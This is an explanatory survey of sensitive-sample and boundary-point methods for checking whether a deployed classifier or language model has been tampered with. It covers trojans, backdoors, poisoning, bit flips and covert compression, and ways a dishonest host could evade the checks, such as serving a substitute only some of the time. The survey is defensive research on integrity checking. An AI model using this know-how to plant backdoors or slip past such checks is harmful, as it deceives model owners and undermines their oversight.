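# Sensitive-sample methods for checking whether a deployed model has been changed

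## Checking a deployed model by querying it

A sensitive sample is an input for which a machine-learning model's output changes when the model's parameters change even slightly. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to every input. Someone who owns a model but runs it on another party's computers can use a few such inputs to check whether it has changed. They record the intact model's answers, send the same inputs again later, and treat a different answer as a sign of change. The intact model is called the reference model, and the copy that answers queries is called the deployed model. Researchers first tried this method on image classifiers in 2018, and by 2026 they had versions for language models behind commercial interfaces.

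### Why a file hash is not enough

In the usual setting, a company trains a classifier, uploads it to a cloud service, and pays the host for each query. The company can then reach the model only through an API, which takes an input and returns an output, and can no longer read the parameters. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) lists three ways the model could be changed: an attacker could alter it on its way to the cloud, or after breaking into the cloud's storage, or the host could replace it with a model that is cheaper to run.

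The owner of an ordinary file could check it by computing a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does, and comparing it with the hash of the original. With a deployed model, the host would have to compute the hash, and a dishonest host can keep the original on disk, hash that, and serve a different model. Asking for the file back does not solve the problem, as He and colleagues point out, because nothing guarantees that the returned file is the one used to answer queries. Models inside devices are similarly hard to check. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, consider a manufacturer whose classifier runs in deployed equipment, where the only practical way to access it may be the classification interface that the device offers to everybody.

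*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent statement of the threat model. The host can read and edit every parameter, inspect each incoming query, choose what to send back, and keep a copy of the original model. The owner has the reference model and a secret set of test inputs with their recorded answers, and whoever runs the test is assumed to be honest. Zecheng He and colleagues exclude attacks on the code that executes the model, and refer the reader to protected hardware such as Intel's SGX enclaves for those.

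### What can happen to the parameters

Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's parameters, whether made to cause harm or to save money. A trojan, or backdoor, makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, but doesn't change its answers on normal inputs. In an example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition model identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as A. J. Buckley. Targeted poisoning retrains the model on doctored examples so that it gets one class wrong, such as stop signs, but stays accurate on the rest. A host can also fine-tune a model, training it further on new data, to make it behave harmfully.

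Compression has the most obvious commercial motive. It shrinks the model by quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits) or pruning (setting the least important weights to zero). He and colleagues cite a case in which it cut the storage for an image classifier 49-fold and lowered accuracy by 0.33%. Hosts of language models have the same motive. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) observe that serving costs are high and customers want fast replies. A host can also replace the model outright. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists a smaller model from the same family and a model from a different family among the possible substitutes.

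Bit flips change the parameters in memory while the file on disk stays intact. An attacker can cause them with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change value. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80% with a single flipped bit. A simple test should catch damage that large, but flips can also be hard to notice. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), one flipped bit can be enough to install a backdoor in some models.

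Changes to a model are hard to notice when they barely affect its accuracy. Le Merrer and Trédan examined a publicly available trojaned version of a face-recognition model, for which the reported loss of accuracy on the original test data averaged 2.35%. An owner who monitors overall accuracy could easily mistake that loss for noise.

### The test, and what the host returns

The owner has a reference model f, and the host runs the deployed model f′. The owner picks inputs v₁, …, vₙ, runs them through f and stores each input with its answer. This stored set is the fingerprint. Later, the owner sends the same inputs to the host, compares f′(vᵢ) with f(vᵢ) for every i, and rejects the deployed model if any pair differs.

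Treating any mismatch as a sign of change assumes that an unchanged model always gives the same output for the same input. This holds for the classifiers in the early experiments but can fail on a live service. A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. If the owner legitimately updates the model, the old fingerprint will probably flag that change too, so He and colleagues have the owner make a new fingerprint after each update.

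How much a single query reveals depends on what the host returns. A classifier computes a probability for each class, and the host may return all the probabilities, the k most likely labels in order (the top-k labels), or only the most likely label (the top-1 label). In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee measured the difference on a trojaned face-recognition model, using sensitive samples found with gradients. With one sample and only the top-1 label, the missing rate (the share of changed models that a test fails to flag) was 5.93%. Adding that label's probability, to two decimal places, reduced the missing rate to 0.43%. With the top three labels, it was 0.00%.

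At full precision, a model's output probabilities carry at least as much information as its ranked labels, since the ranking follows from them. Rounded probabilities can miss a change that the ranking shows, because two unlikely classes can swap places while both their probabilities still round to zero. In 2018 experiments, He and colleagues compressed the weights of a seven-layer, ten-class classifier from 32 bits to 8 and tested whether one sensitive sample could detect the change. They detected it 50.29% of the time from the top-1 label, 71.21% from all ten probabilities at two decimals, and 100% from the top three labels.

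A tester with white-box access can read the model's parameters, one with grey-box access sees output probabilities, and one with black-box access sees only labels or text. (Many papers use "black-box" for both of the last two.) Le Merrer and Trédan assume the tester sees only labels, partly because services have reason to withhold probabilities, which help outsiders copy the model. Some language-model services return log-probabilities for a few top tokens (the word fragments these models read and write), but *API-TAIL* (2026) assumes an auditor who sees only the returned text.

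An owner who can get only labels from the deployed model may still have all the weights of the reference model, and can use them to choose the test inputs. The gradient method of He and colleagues uses white-box access to the reference model to prepare the inputs, then checks the deployed model through its API.

### Why ordinary inputs miss small changes

A classifier with two weights, w = (1, −1), can show the problem. It scores an input x = (x₁, x₂) as w·x = x₁ − x₂, and the sign of the score decides the class. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Someone then changes w to (0.97, −1).

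The input (0.51, 0.50) had a score of +0.01. Its new score is 0.97 × 0.51 − 0.50 = −0.0053, so its label flips. The input (0.9, 0.1) goes from 0.80 to 0.773 and keeps its label. Its score changed more, by 0.027 against 0.0153, but it started much farther from the boundary. Only the first label flips because that input has a smaller margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. In this small example, the margin is the distance of the score from zero.

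Suppose that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1. Labels change only where x₂ lies between 0.97x₁ and x₁, a region with an area of 0.015, so 98.5% of ordinary inputs get the same label before and after. Probabilities would help here, because the standard logistic formula turns the scores 0.80 and 0.773 into probabilities of 0.690 and 0.684, which differ when rounded to two decimals (0.69 and 0.68) but not to one.

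Some changes to a model affect none of its labels. Doubling the weights to (2, −2) changes both parameters but leaves every label in the square the same. Under Le Merrer and Trédan's definition, a tester who sees only labels can distinguish two models if and only if their labels differ on some input. The ideal test would be a single input whose label flips under every possible attack. They think finding one is very unlikely, so they use small sets of inputs whose labels are each likely to flip.

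How small a set can be follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one test input changes its label under a given change to the model. If the n inputs are independent, the probability that all of them keep their labels, and the test misses the change, is

(1 − p)^n.

For the sliver above, p is 0.015, and 100 random inputs still miss the change 22% of the time. Getting the missing rate below 1% takes 305. In general n must exceed log(0.01)/log(1 − p), which comes to 459 queries at p = 0.01 and 7 at p = 0.5. (Le Merrer and Trédan, who give the formula, round down to 458 and 6.)

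Measured values of p for ordinary images vary widely with the kind of change. Hoque and colleagues modified three image classifiers on each of three datasets and counted how often the top-1 label of an ordinary image changed. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for their averages.

| Change to the model | Ordinary images whose label changed | Queries for a missing rate under 1% |
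|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 1,917 |
| Targeted attack on one sample | 0.86% | 534 |
| Up to five bit flips | 2.33% | 196 |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 70 |
| Pruning of 5% to 40% of weights | 11.61% | 38 |
| Quantization to between 8 and 4 bits | 21.09% | 20 |

These query counts are probably too low, because each rate is an average over 45 modified models, some much more heavily altered than others, and the mildly altered ones account for most of the misses. If a single query has a 0.02 probability of detecting one quantized copy and a 0.40 probability of detecting another, the average is 0.21, but twenty queries would miss the first copy 67% of the time.

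The independence assumption holds for ordinary images drawn at random. He et al. needed 126 of them to reduce the missing rate for a compressed model to 1%. By the formula, a rate of one in ten thousand should take twice as many images (252), and one in a hundred million should take four times as many (504). They counted 252 and 502. With sensitive samples, eight were enough for the 1% rate, or five according to another of their tables. Independence is a less safe assumption for sensitive samples, since inputs from the same search procedure may miss the same changes.

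A host can also lower p without changing the substitute model. In the setting of *API-TAIL*, a dishonest host answers each request from the substitute with probability ρ and from the genuine model otherwise. For a test that compares labels, the chance of a mismatch per query then falls from p to ρp. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the number of queries needed rises from 7 to 90.

### Ownership fingerprints have the opposite aim

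Researchers also use "fingerprint" for a way of proving who owns a model. The owner suspects that someone else's service runs a stolen copy, which the thief may well have fine-tuned or compressed, so the identifying answers have to survive such changes. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) plant a 64-bit signature in a language model using 192 questions with two possible answers each. The answers form 24 groups of eight, and an error-correcting code recovers the signature even if eight groups are wrong. On three open-weight models, they recovered it every time after fine-tuning, pruning, merging with another model, and 4-bit quantization.

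A check for tampering would have to flag all of those modified copies, and a single changed answer would be enough to flag a copy. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between the two aims, and cite earlier work in which ownership-style fingerprinting failed to detect that a host had substituted a quantized model.

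## 2018–2019: inputs chosen by how strongly the weights affect the output

Zecheng He and colleagues proposed the first method for making sensitive samples in 2018 and published a shorter conference version with further tests in 2019. They start from an ordinary image, compute how strongly the reference model's outputs for that image depend on its weights, and adjust the pixels to increase that dependence. The model's owner can do this without any information about the attack.

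### From an unknown change to a gradient

Write f(W, x) for the class probabilities that a model with weights W gives for an image x, and fᵢ for the probability of class i. Tampering changes the weights from W to W + Δw. The best test image is the one whose outputs change most, so the owner wants the x that maximises

Σᵢ (fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x))².

The owner can't compute this sum without knowing Δw. He and colleagues get around the problem with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point by a straight line:

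fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw.

Here gᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂W is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The squared change in output i is then about (gᵢ · Δw)². He and colleagues treat this as proportional to ‖gᵢ‖², the sum of the squared entries of gᵢ, and add up over the classes to get the sensitivity

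S = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖∂f/∂W‖².

The norm on the right is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Since S doesn't contain Δw, the owner can compute S from the reference model alone.

The proportionality doesn't hold for any particular Δw, because g · Δw also depends on the angle between g and Δw. A change at right angles to g leaves the output unchanged to first order, however large S is. In the two-weight classifier with score x₁ − x₂, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input, so the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same squared gradient, 0.82. But lowering the first weight by 0.03 changes the score of (0.9, 0.1) by 0.027 and the score of (0.1, 0.9) by only 0.003.

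What does hold is a statement about averages. Suppose Δw is random, with mean zero and covariance σ²I, meaning that the changes to different weights are uncorrelated and all have variance σ². Then

E[(g · Δw)²] = gᵀ E[Δw Δwᵀ] g = σ²‖g‖²,

and ranking images by S is the same as ranking them by their expected squared output change. Real tampering doesn't look like this. Pruning moves small weights to zero, and the trojan attack that He and colleagues tested retrains the weights between a few chosen neurons and the output. If the covariance is some other matrix Σ, the expected change is gᵀΣg, and the image with the highest S may not be the best one.

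An owner who doesn't know what the attacker will do can reasonably assume that all directions of weight change are equally likely. But the derivation then doesn't guarantee that the method will detect any particular attack, so evidence that it works has to come from experiments. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, make a similar assumption about the directions in which tampering shifts a decision boundary.

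The expansion is also accurate only when Δw is small. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so a straight-line estimate must eventually fail as the change grows. This is probably a lesser problem, since large changes are usually easy to detect.

### Where the sensitivity is highest

The derivation never mentions decision boundaries, but maximising S moves images towards them. For a two-class model with the logistic formula, let p be the probability of the first class. Its gradient is

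∂p/∂w = p(1 − p) x,

and since the other class has probability 1 − p, the sensitivity comes to S = 2p²(1 − p)²‖x‖². The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2, which is the decision boundary. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099. Because S contains the square of this factor, an input on the boundary has about 640 times the sensitivity of an input with the same ‖x‖ that the model classifies with 99% confidence.

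This depends on f being a probability. If f were the raw score (the logit), its gradient would be x, with no factor making it larger near the boundary. He and colleagues define the output as the result of a softmax, which turns the scores for several classes into probabilities, so the gradient includes the factor.

The other factor, ‖x‖², makes sensitivity higher for inputs with large values. In the square where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, the two-weight classifier is most sensitive at (1, 1), which is on the boundary and is the brightest possible input. When He and colleagues made sensitive samples for a single-layer face-recognition model, the images were similarly brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum value of 255. They attribute this to the step that clips pixels to the valid range, and the ‖x‖² factor explains why the pixels were rising towards that limit.

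With more than two classes, the same calculation works for the last layer of a network. Let h be the list of neuron outputs that feed into that layer. Leaving out the bias terms, the sensitivity to the last layer's weights is

S = ‖h‖² · (Q + Q² − 2R), where Q = Σᵢ pᵢ² and R = Σᵢ pᵢ³.

The bracket equals 0.25 if two classes share all the probability equally, 0.22 for a three-way tie and 0.09 for a ten-way tie. It can't exceed 0.25, because R is at least Q², so the bracket is at most Q − Q². For a given ‖h‖, this objective is therefore highest when two classes each have probability 0.5.

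An input with a high S does not necessarily have a label that flips easily, because S measures how far the probabilities move, not whether the move exceeds the margin. For the two-weight classifier, S is 0.075 at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.064 at (0.51, 0.50), but only the second input changed its label when the first weight fell to 0.97. Ranking by S therefore puts these two inputs in the wrong order for someone who sees only labels.

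### The search

The search for a sensitive sample is projected gradient ascent, and works as follows:

1. Take a natural image v₀ from the same kind of data that the model handles, and set v = v₀.
2. Compute the sensitivity of each output to the weights at v, and find how the sum of these sensitivities changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the sum.
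4. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, 0 to 255 for an image.
5. Repeat until v differs from v₀ by more than a threshold ε, or until 1,000 steps have passed.

Step 2 differentiates twice, first with respect to the weights to get S and then with respect to the pixels, so each iteration takes more computation than in ordinary training. He and colleagues took an average of 3.2 seconds to generate one sample on a single graphics card.

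The threshold ε keeps the sample looking like a normal input, so that a host who inspects the queries can't easily pick out the tests. He and colleagues found that limiting the relative distance from the original image, ‖v − v₀‖/‖v₀‖, worked better than limiting the plain distance. Their paper also shows that without the limit, sensitivity climbs steeply and then levels off, while visible artefacts build up in the image. An owner therefore has to balance how sensitive a sample is against how normal it looks. In the published examples that use the limit, the faces show mild artefacts and the traffic signs look much like the originals.

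He and colleagues also tested simpler alterations to face images, using random noise, rotation or distortion. All three detected the trojan more often than the original images did, but less often than sensitive samples, which also looked the most natural of the four altered kinds. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from moving an image away from those the model handles confidently, although the gradient search adds a good deal more.

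### Inactive neurons

One sample can have a high S and still reveal nothing about many of the weights. Most image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose a neuron has output α, and a weight w carries that output to a neuron in the next layer, whose total input is u. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u) · α.

If α is zero, so is the derivative, and He and colleagues conclude that a small change to w will not show in the output. For these outgoing weights, a change of any size has no effect for this image as long as the neuron stays inactive, because the weight multiplies zero. A few strongly active neurons can make the sum S large, which hides the problem.

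The remedy, called Maximum Active-Neuron Cover, is to choose a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. The owner generates a large pool of sensitive samples (100 in the 2018 experiments, 500 in the 2019 ones) and records which neurons each one activates. The owner then picks the sample that activates the most neurons and repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

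Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The greedy procedure is a standard substitute and always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size.

For a face-recognition network, ten samples selected in this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. The other 800 were inactive for all ten images, so an attacker could have set their outgoing weights to any values without changing any answer in the test. A trojan that worked through neurons that normal faces rarely activate could therefore go unnoticed in principle, although the trojan that He and colleagues tested was detected.

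Coverage counts a neuron as active if its output is above zero, so it doesn't measure how strongly a weight change would affect the model's output, but it still seems to pick good samples. Against one of the poisoning attacks in the 2018 paper, selecting by coverage raised the detection rate by 15 percentage points with one sample and by 7 with two. A single sample can't be chosen to complement others, so the procedure takes the image with the most active neurons. This probably helps because the factor ‖h‖² tends to grow with the number of active neurons.

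The same applies to methods that aim directly for the decision boundary. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) argues that if a method places inputs at the boundary with something like an adversarial attack and has no step to activate neurons, the inputs may end up on a part of the boundary that barely moves when the weights change. In the formula for S, the probabilities would be tied but ‖h‖ would be small.

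### Only the last layer

Although the definition of S allows any subset of the weights, He and colleagues computed it only for the last layer. Their reasons were that all existing attacks had to modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. Using only the last layer also makes the calculation much smaller.

The claim about attacks is too strong as a general rule. A bit flip can hit a weight in any layer, and someone who fine-tunes a model can freeze the last layer and train the rest. The test may still detect such changes, because they alter h and therefore the scores, and the label may flip if two classes are nearly tied. But the objective doesn't measure how much h would change, and the main experiments used attacks that altered the last layer, so they don't show how well the samples detect a change confined to earlier layers.

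### Four attacks on three models

The trojan experiment used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, trained to recognise faces with 74.8% accuracy. The attacker picked neurons that strongly affect the outputs, reconstructed training data from the model, added a trigger to that data, and retrained the weights leading from those neurons to the output. The resulting model misclassified every face that carried the trigger.

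For the two poisoning attacks, He and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on German traffic signs, where it reached 95.6% accuracy. One attack retrained the model to misread stop signs as some other sign and succeeded 98.6% of the time, while the other retrained it to read them as a 100 km/h speed limit and succeeded 87.3% of the time. For the compression attack, they reduced the weights of the ten-class classifier to 8 bits and then retrained it to recover accuracy, which ended at 86.94%, down from 87.59%.

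This table gives the missing rates from the top-1 label alone, for samples selected by coverage, averaged over 10,000 repeats.

| Attack | 1 sample | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning, any wrong sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning, speed-limit sign | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
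| Compression to 8 bits | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 1.81% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

Compression was by far the hardest change to detect. If an input sits exactly on the boundary between two classes, and the change is equally likely to push it either way, its label stays the same half the time, which is close to the one-sample result of 48.93%. The match could be a coincidence, since the classifier has ten classes and the samples need not sit exactly on a boundary. The retraining attacks push the model in a consistent direction, which may be why one sample was usually enough to detect them.

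Restoring the compressed model's accuracy did not hide the compression. Accuracy fell by about 3.5 points in the 2018 experiment, from 87.6% to 84.1%, and by only 0.65 points in the 2019 version, but a single sample failed to detect the change about as often in both. This is the most useful result in the two papers for an owner, because a host who compresses a model to save money has good reason to protect its accuracy.

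### How many queries the method saves

He and colleagues also counted the queries needed to reach a given missing rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, one in a hundred million, the counts were:

| Attack | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples picked at random | Sensitive samples selected by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| Poisoning, any wrong sign | 332 | 14 | 4 |
| Poisoning, speed-limit sign | 309 | 11 | 3 |
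| Compression to 8 bits | 502 | 78 | 31 |

The largest saving is for the speed-limit attack, where 3 queries are as effective as 309. For compression, the number of queries falls by a factor of about 16. If the answers are independent, the figure of 78 randomly picked samples implies that each has a 21% chance of changing its label, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary image. Selecting samples by coverage then cuts the number of queries by more than half.

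He and colleagues measured the 10⁻⁸ miss rate by repeating the experiment 10⁸ times. At 3.2 seconds per sample, generating even one new sample for each repeat would have taken ten years on their machine, so they must have redrawn samples from a stored pool. They also appear to have used one modified model for each attack. If so, the rate measures how often a draw from the pool fails to detect that particular model, and it doesn't mean that only one tampered model in a hundred million would escape. Even for the draws it is a rough estimate, since 10⁸ repeats at that rate should produce about one miss.

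The compression results also suggest that the selected samples complement one another, as the coverage procedure intends. If the samples were independent and each missed the change 48.93% of the time, all eight would miss it 0.4893⁸ = 0.33% of the time. The measured rate was 0.04%, about one-eighth of that. For two samples, the expected rate under independence is 23.9%, and the measured rate was 15.56%.

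The query counts suggest the opposite. By those counts, reducing the compression missing rate to 0.1% takes 18 selected samples, whereas independence predicts 10 and the table of missing rates implies at most 8. He and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their 2018 results, with a missing rate of 0.13% for eight samples, fit the table better. It seems safe to conclude that a handful of samples was enough for the trojan and poisoning attacks, and that compression needed between eight and twenty for a missing rate of 0.1%. The evidence that coverage makes the samples complementary is weaker than the missing rates alone suggest.

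### Random changes to the weights

The derivation assumes a random Δw, which none of the four attacks resembles. He and colleagues tested a closer case in a separate experiment on the single-layer face-recognition model, which distinguishes 40 people with 95.0% accuracy. They added Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to a randomly chosen share of the weights, from 0.1% to 80%. When they altered 1% of the weights, they detected more than 95% of the changes.

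This is a fair but easy test of the theory. In a single-layer model, S covers all the weights, and there are no hidden neurons that could be inactive. The noise was probably also large compared with the weights, which are mostly well below one in trained networks. The result supports using S when the change has no preferred direction, but it provides little evidence about small changes deep inside a large network.

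### More detailed outputs

Returning more than the top-1 label usually improved detection, by an amount that varied with the model. For the attack that made the traffic-sign model misread stop signs as any other sign, one sample detected the change 87.68% of the time using only the top label. Returning all the class probabilities, rounded to two decimals, raised this only to 88.76%, while returning the top three labels raised it to 100%. For the speed-limit attack, any extra output raised one-sample detection from 97.90% to 100%.

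With two samples, the detection rate for compression was 84.68% with the label and 69.92% with the top-1 probability at two decimals. Extra information can't weaken a test if the tester uses all of it, so He and colleagues must have compared the probability and ignored the label. An owner should compare everything the host returns.

They explain the drop by saying that most of the top-1 probabilities round to 100%. This is surprising for sensitive samples. An image at a two-way tie has a top-1 probability near 50%, so a change that pushed it to 100% would be obvious from the probability alone. The comparison failed so often that many samples must have had probabilities near 100% in the reference model too, which would put them well away from any boundary.

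The factor p(1 − p) may explain this. It makes S highest at the boundary but almost flat where the model is nearly certain. Searches from natural images often start in that flat region, where gradient ascent has very little slope to follow. Adam, the optimiser that He and colleagues used, rescales its steps and should partly compensate for the small gradients, but a search can still run out of steps or reach the limit ε before it gets near the boundary. If this is what happened, a search aimed directly at the boundary should find better samples from the same starting images.

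### How the method held up

He and colleagues report no false positives in any of these experiments. They also tested an attacker who knows the method and fine-tunes the poisoned model on sensitive samples of their own. This made the tampering easier to detect. With one sample, the missing rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for one poisoning attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the other.

Later methods outperform this one on most attacks. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes methods based on decision boundaries as clearly better at detection than those that maximise a gradient-defined sensitivity. The trojan attack was the exception in the 2024 comparison by Bai and colleagues. On two datasets, a single gradient-based sample did slightly better against it than a sample placed where two classes meet. They attribute this to the gradient-based sample's sensitivity to the last layer, which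 trojan attacks alter heavily.

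## 2019: inputs placed at the decision boundary by adversarial attacks

When a service returns only a label, a test input can reveal a change to the model only if that label changes. A sample found by the gradient method may lie too far from any decision boundary for that to happen. Le Merrer and Trédan started from this label-only case in *TamperNN* (March 2019). They call their test inputs markers, and one of their algorithms, BADV, finds them with an adversarial attack, a search for a small input change that alters a model's prediction.

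### When a label flips

Suppose the reference model gives an input its highest score, z_a, for class a and its next highest, z_b, for class b. The margin is m = z_a − z_b. A change to the weights adds δ_a to the first score and δ_b to the second, so class b overtakes class a if

δ_b − δ_a > m.

The left side is the response, and the label flips when the response exceeds the margin. With more than two classes, any other class can become the predicted label if its score rises enough relative to class a's to close the gap between them.

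For a small weight change Δw, the response is approximately (g_b − g_a) · Δw, where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the weights. If the entries of Δw are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability that b overtakes a is

1 − Φ(m / (σ‖g_b − g_a‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The gradient matters here only in proportion to the margin.

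The two-weight classifier with score x₁ − x₂ shows how the two interact. It has a single score, so the margin is the score's distance from zero and the gradient is the input itself. With σ = 0.03, the formula gives:

| Input | Margin | Size of gradient | Chance that the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.906 | practically zero |
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.01 | 0.714 | 32% |
| (0.105, 0.095) | 0.01 | 0.142 | 0.9% |
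| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.707 | 50% |

The input with the largest gradient almost never flips, because its margin is nearly 30 times the typical response. Of the two inputs with a margin of 0.01, one flips about 35 times as often as the other, and only the gradient can explain the difference. An input near the boundary can therefore be a poor marker if its scores barely respond to changes in the weights, which is the weakness that *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* points out. An input exactly on the boundary flips with any response in the right direction, however small.

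The 50% in the last row is the most a single marker between two classes can detect when the change has no preferred direction. An owner can detect more by placing markers on both sides of the same stretch of boundary. In the example, (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) lie on opposite sides, and a change that fails to flip one will often flip the other. The pair misses about 36% of random changes, whereas two independent markers with the same flip rate would miss 46%. As the margins shrink towards zero, the pair's miss rate also approaches zero, while that of two independent markers approaches 25%.

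### Stopping an attack at the boundary

The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest adversarial attacks. It computes how the model's loss J, a measure of its error on the correct label, depends on each pixel of an image x. It then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Someone who wants to detect tampering has to stop the image beside the boundary, whereas an attacker usually tries to push it well past, because an image deep inside the wrong class is more likely to fool other models too.

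In the two-weight classifier, suppose the attack starts from (0.9, 0.1), where the score is 0.80. It lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, so the score falls by 2ε. With ε = 0.5, the attack succeeds and ends at (0.4, 0.6), where the score is −0.2. But this input is useless for detecting a small change in the model, because the label stays the same if the first weight falls from 1 to 0.97. With ε = 0.395, the attack ends at (0.505, 0.495), where the score is 0.01, and the same weight change flips the label.

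The best ε differs from image to image, so a fixed value will leave some images short of the boundary and carry others far beyond it. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) published a version of the attack that finds the stopping point automatically. It takes many small steps, each proportional to the difference between the two highest class probabilities, so the steps get shorter as the image approaches the boundary. If the image crosses the boundary, the next step reverses direction. If the steps become too small to change the prediction, the procedure enlarges them until they do. The search ends when the difference in probability is below 10⁻⁶, or ideally 10⁻⁷, and usually takes a few hundred steps on networks of 20 and 32 layers.

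Schlögl and colleagues instead wanted to infer from the label what kind of processor had run the model. With identical weights, the model labelled one of their images a shirt on some processors and a coat on others. An owner looking for changed weights should therefore stop the attack slightly short of the decision boundary, at a margin larger than the rounding differences between machines.

Unlike the gradient method, this kind of search doesn't stall where the model is nearly certain, because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. It also differentiates once instead of twice. However, it isn't designed to increase the response, and the owner still needs the reference model's weights to compute the gradients.

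### Boundary points began as ownership marks

In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) had already used boundary points for the opposite purpose, marking a model so that its owner could recognise a stolen copy behind an API.

The scheme uses the fast gradient sign method to make two kinds of input. "True adversaries" cross the boundary, so the model misclassifies them, while "false adversaries" move towards the boundary but keep their correct label. The owner collects equal numbers of the two and fine-tunes the model until it classifies all of them correctly, which bends the boundary slightly around those points. To check a suspected copy, the owner queries it with the same points and counts the wrong answers. With 100 points, the test identifies the model as a copy if it makes 42 errors or fewer. An unrelated model should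 make about 50, assuming it is equally likely to be right or wrong on each point.

Le Merrer and colleagues tested the marks on three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The MLP has two fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons each, the CNN has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one, and the IRNN has a recurrent layer. To see whether the marks survived, they then modified the marked networks in several ways, including pruning, compression by singular value decomposition (which approximates a weight matrix with smaller ones), and fine-tuning on 1,000 new adversarial images. The table gives the average share of the 100 marks that the modified network got wrong.

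| Change to the marked model | CNN | IRNN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning of 25% of weights | 0.05% | 14.0% | 0.36% |
| Pruning of 50% of weights | 0.26% | 59.9% | 0.70% |
| Singular value compression, 25% | 1.87% | not tested | 0.39% |
| Fine-tuning on new adversarial images | 17.8% | 37.4% | 27.7% |

Among these averages, the owner fails to identify the copy only for the IRNN with half its weights pruned, where the error count is well above 42. The same errors would make a tampering check succeed. If the answers are independent, six queries would reduce the missing rate for that change to below 1%. The CNN with half its weights pruned would need 1,749 queries to reach the same rate. Accuracy would reveal little in either case, since the pruned IRNN still scored 98.7% and the pruned CNN 98.4%.

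These rates probably understate how well boundary points can detect changes. Le Merrer and colleagues used a fixed ε of 0.25, so the attack did not stop at the boundary, and they then fine-tuned the model to classify the points reliably. Both choices would tend to increase the margins. The differences between the networks are still too large to ignore, since with this method, removing half of a CNN's weights could go almost undetected.

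The rates are high for fine-tuning on adversarial images because this training, by design, moves the decision boundary near images like the marks. In the CNN and the MLP, it therefore changes many more of the marks' labels than pruning does.

Marking also lowered the MLP's accuracy, by 0.4% on average with 20 embedded points and by 0.8% with 100. Tamper detection avoids this loss because it leaves the reference model unchanged.

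### The algorithms in TamperNN

*TamperNN* describes three algorithms for making markers, plus a baseline. BADV uses adversarial examples close to the boundary and so works mainly by reducing the margin. WGHT perturbs the weights of the reference model and looks for inputs whose labels change. GRID uses grid-like inputs, and the baseline, SM, uses ordinary ones.

WGHT applies the flip condition most directly. If a small perturbation changes an input's label, the input's response is larger than its margin, so the owner doesn't have to estimate either one separately. The method also needs no gradients, so the owner can use it on a model they can run and edit but can't easily differentiate.

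However, choosing markers from existing inputs in this way takes a large pool and many model runs. If a perturbation flips 1.5% of ordinary inputs, as in the two-weight example, a pool of 1,000 candidates yields about 15 markers. Testing the pool on 20 perturbed copies of the model, to find the inputs that flip most often, would take 20,000 runs in addition to the 1,000 on the reference model. An adversarial attack can move almost any starting image to the boundary, so it depends much less on a large pool.

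The perturbations are also based on an assumption about what tampering looks like. An input whose label flips under random noise may not flip under a backdoor, which changes particular weights in a coordinated way. BADV depends less on such an assumption when it chooses a point, but whether the point's label flips still depends on which way the tampering moves the boundary there.

### From digit classifiers to larger models

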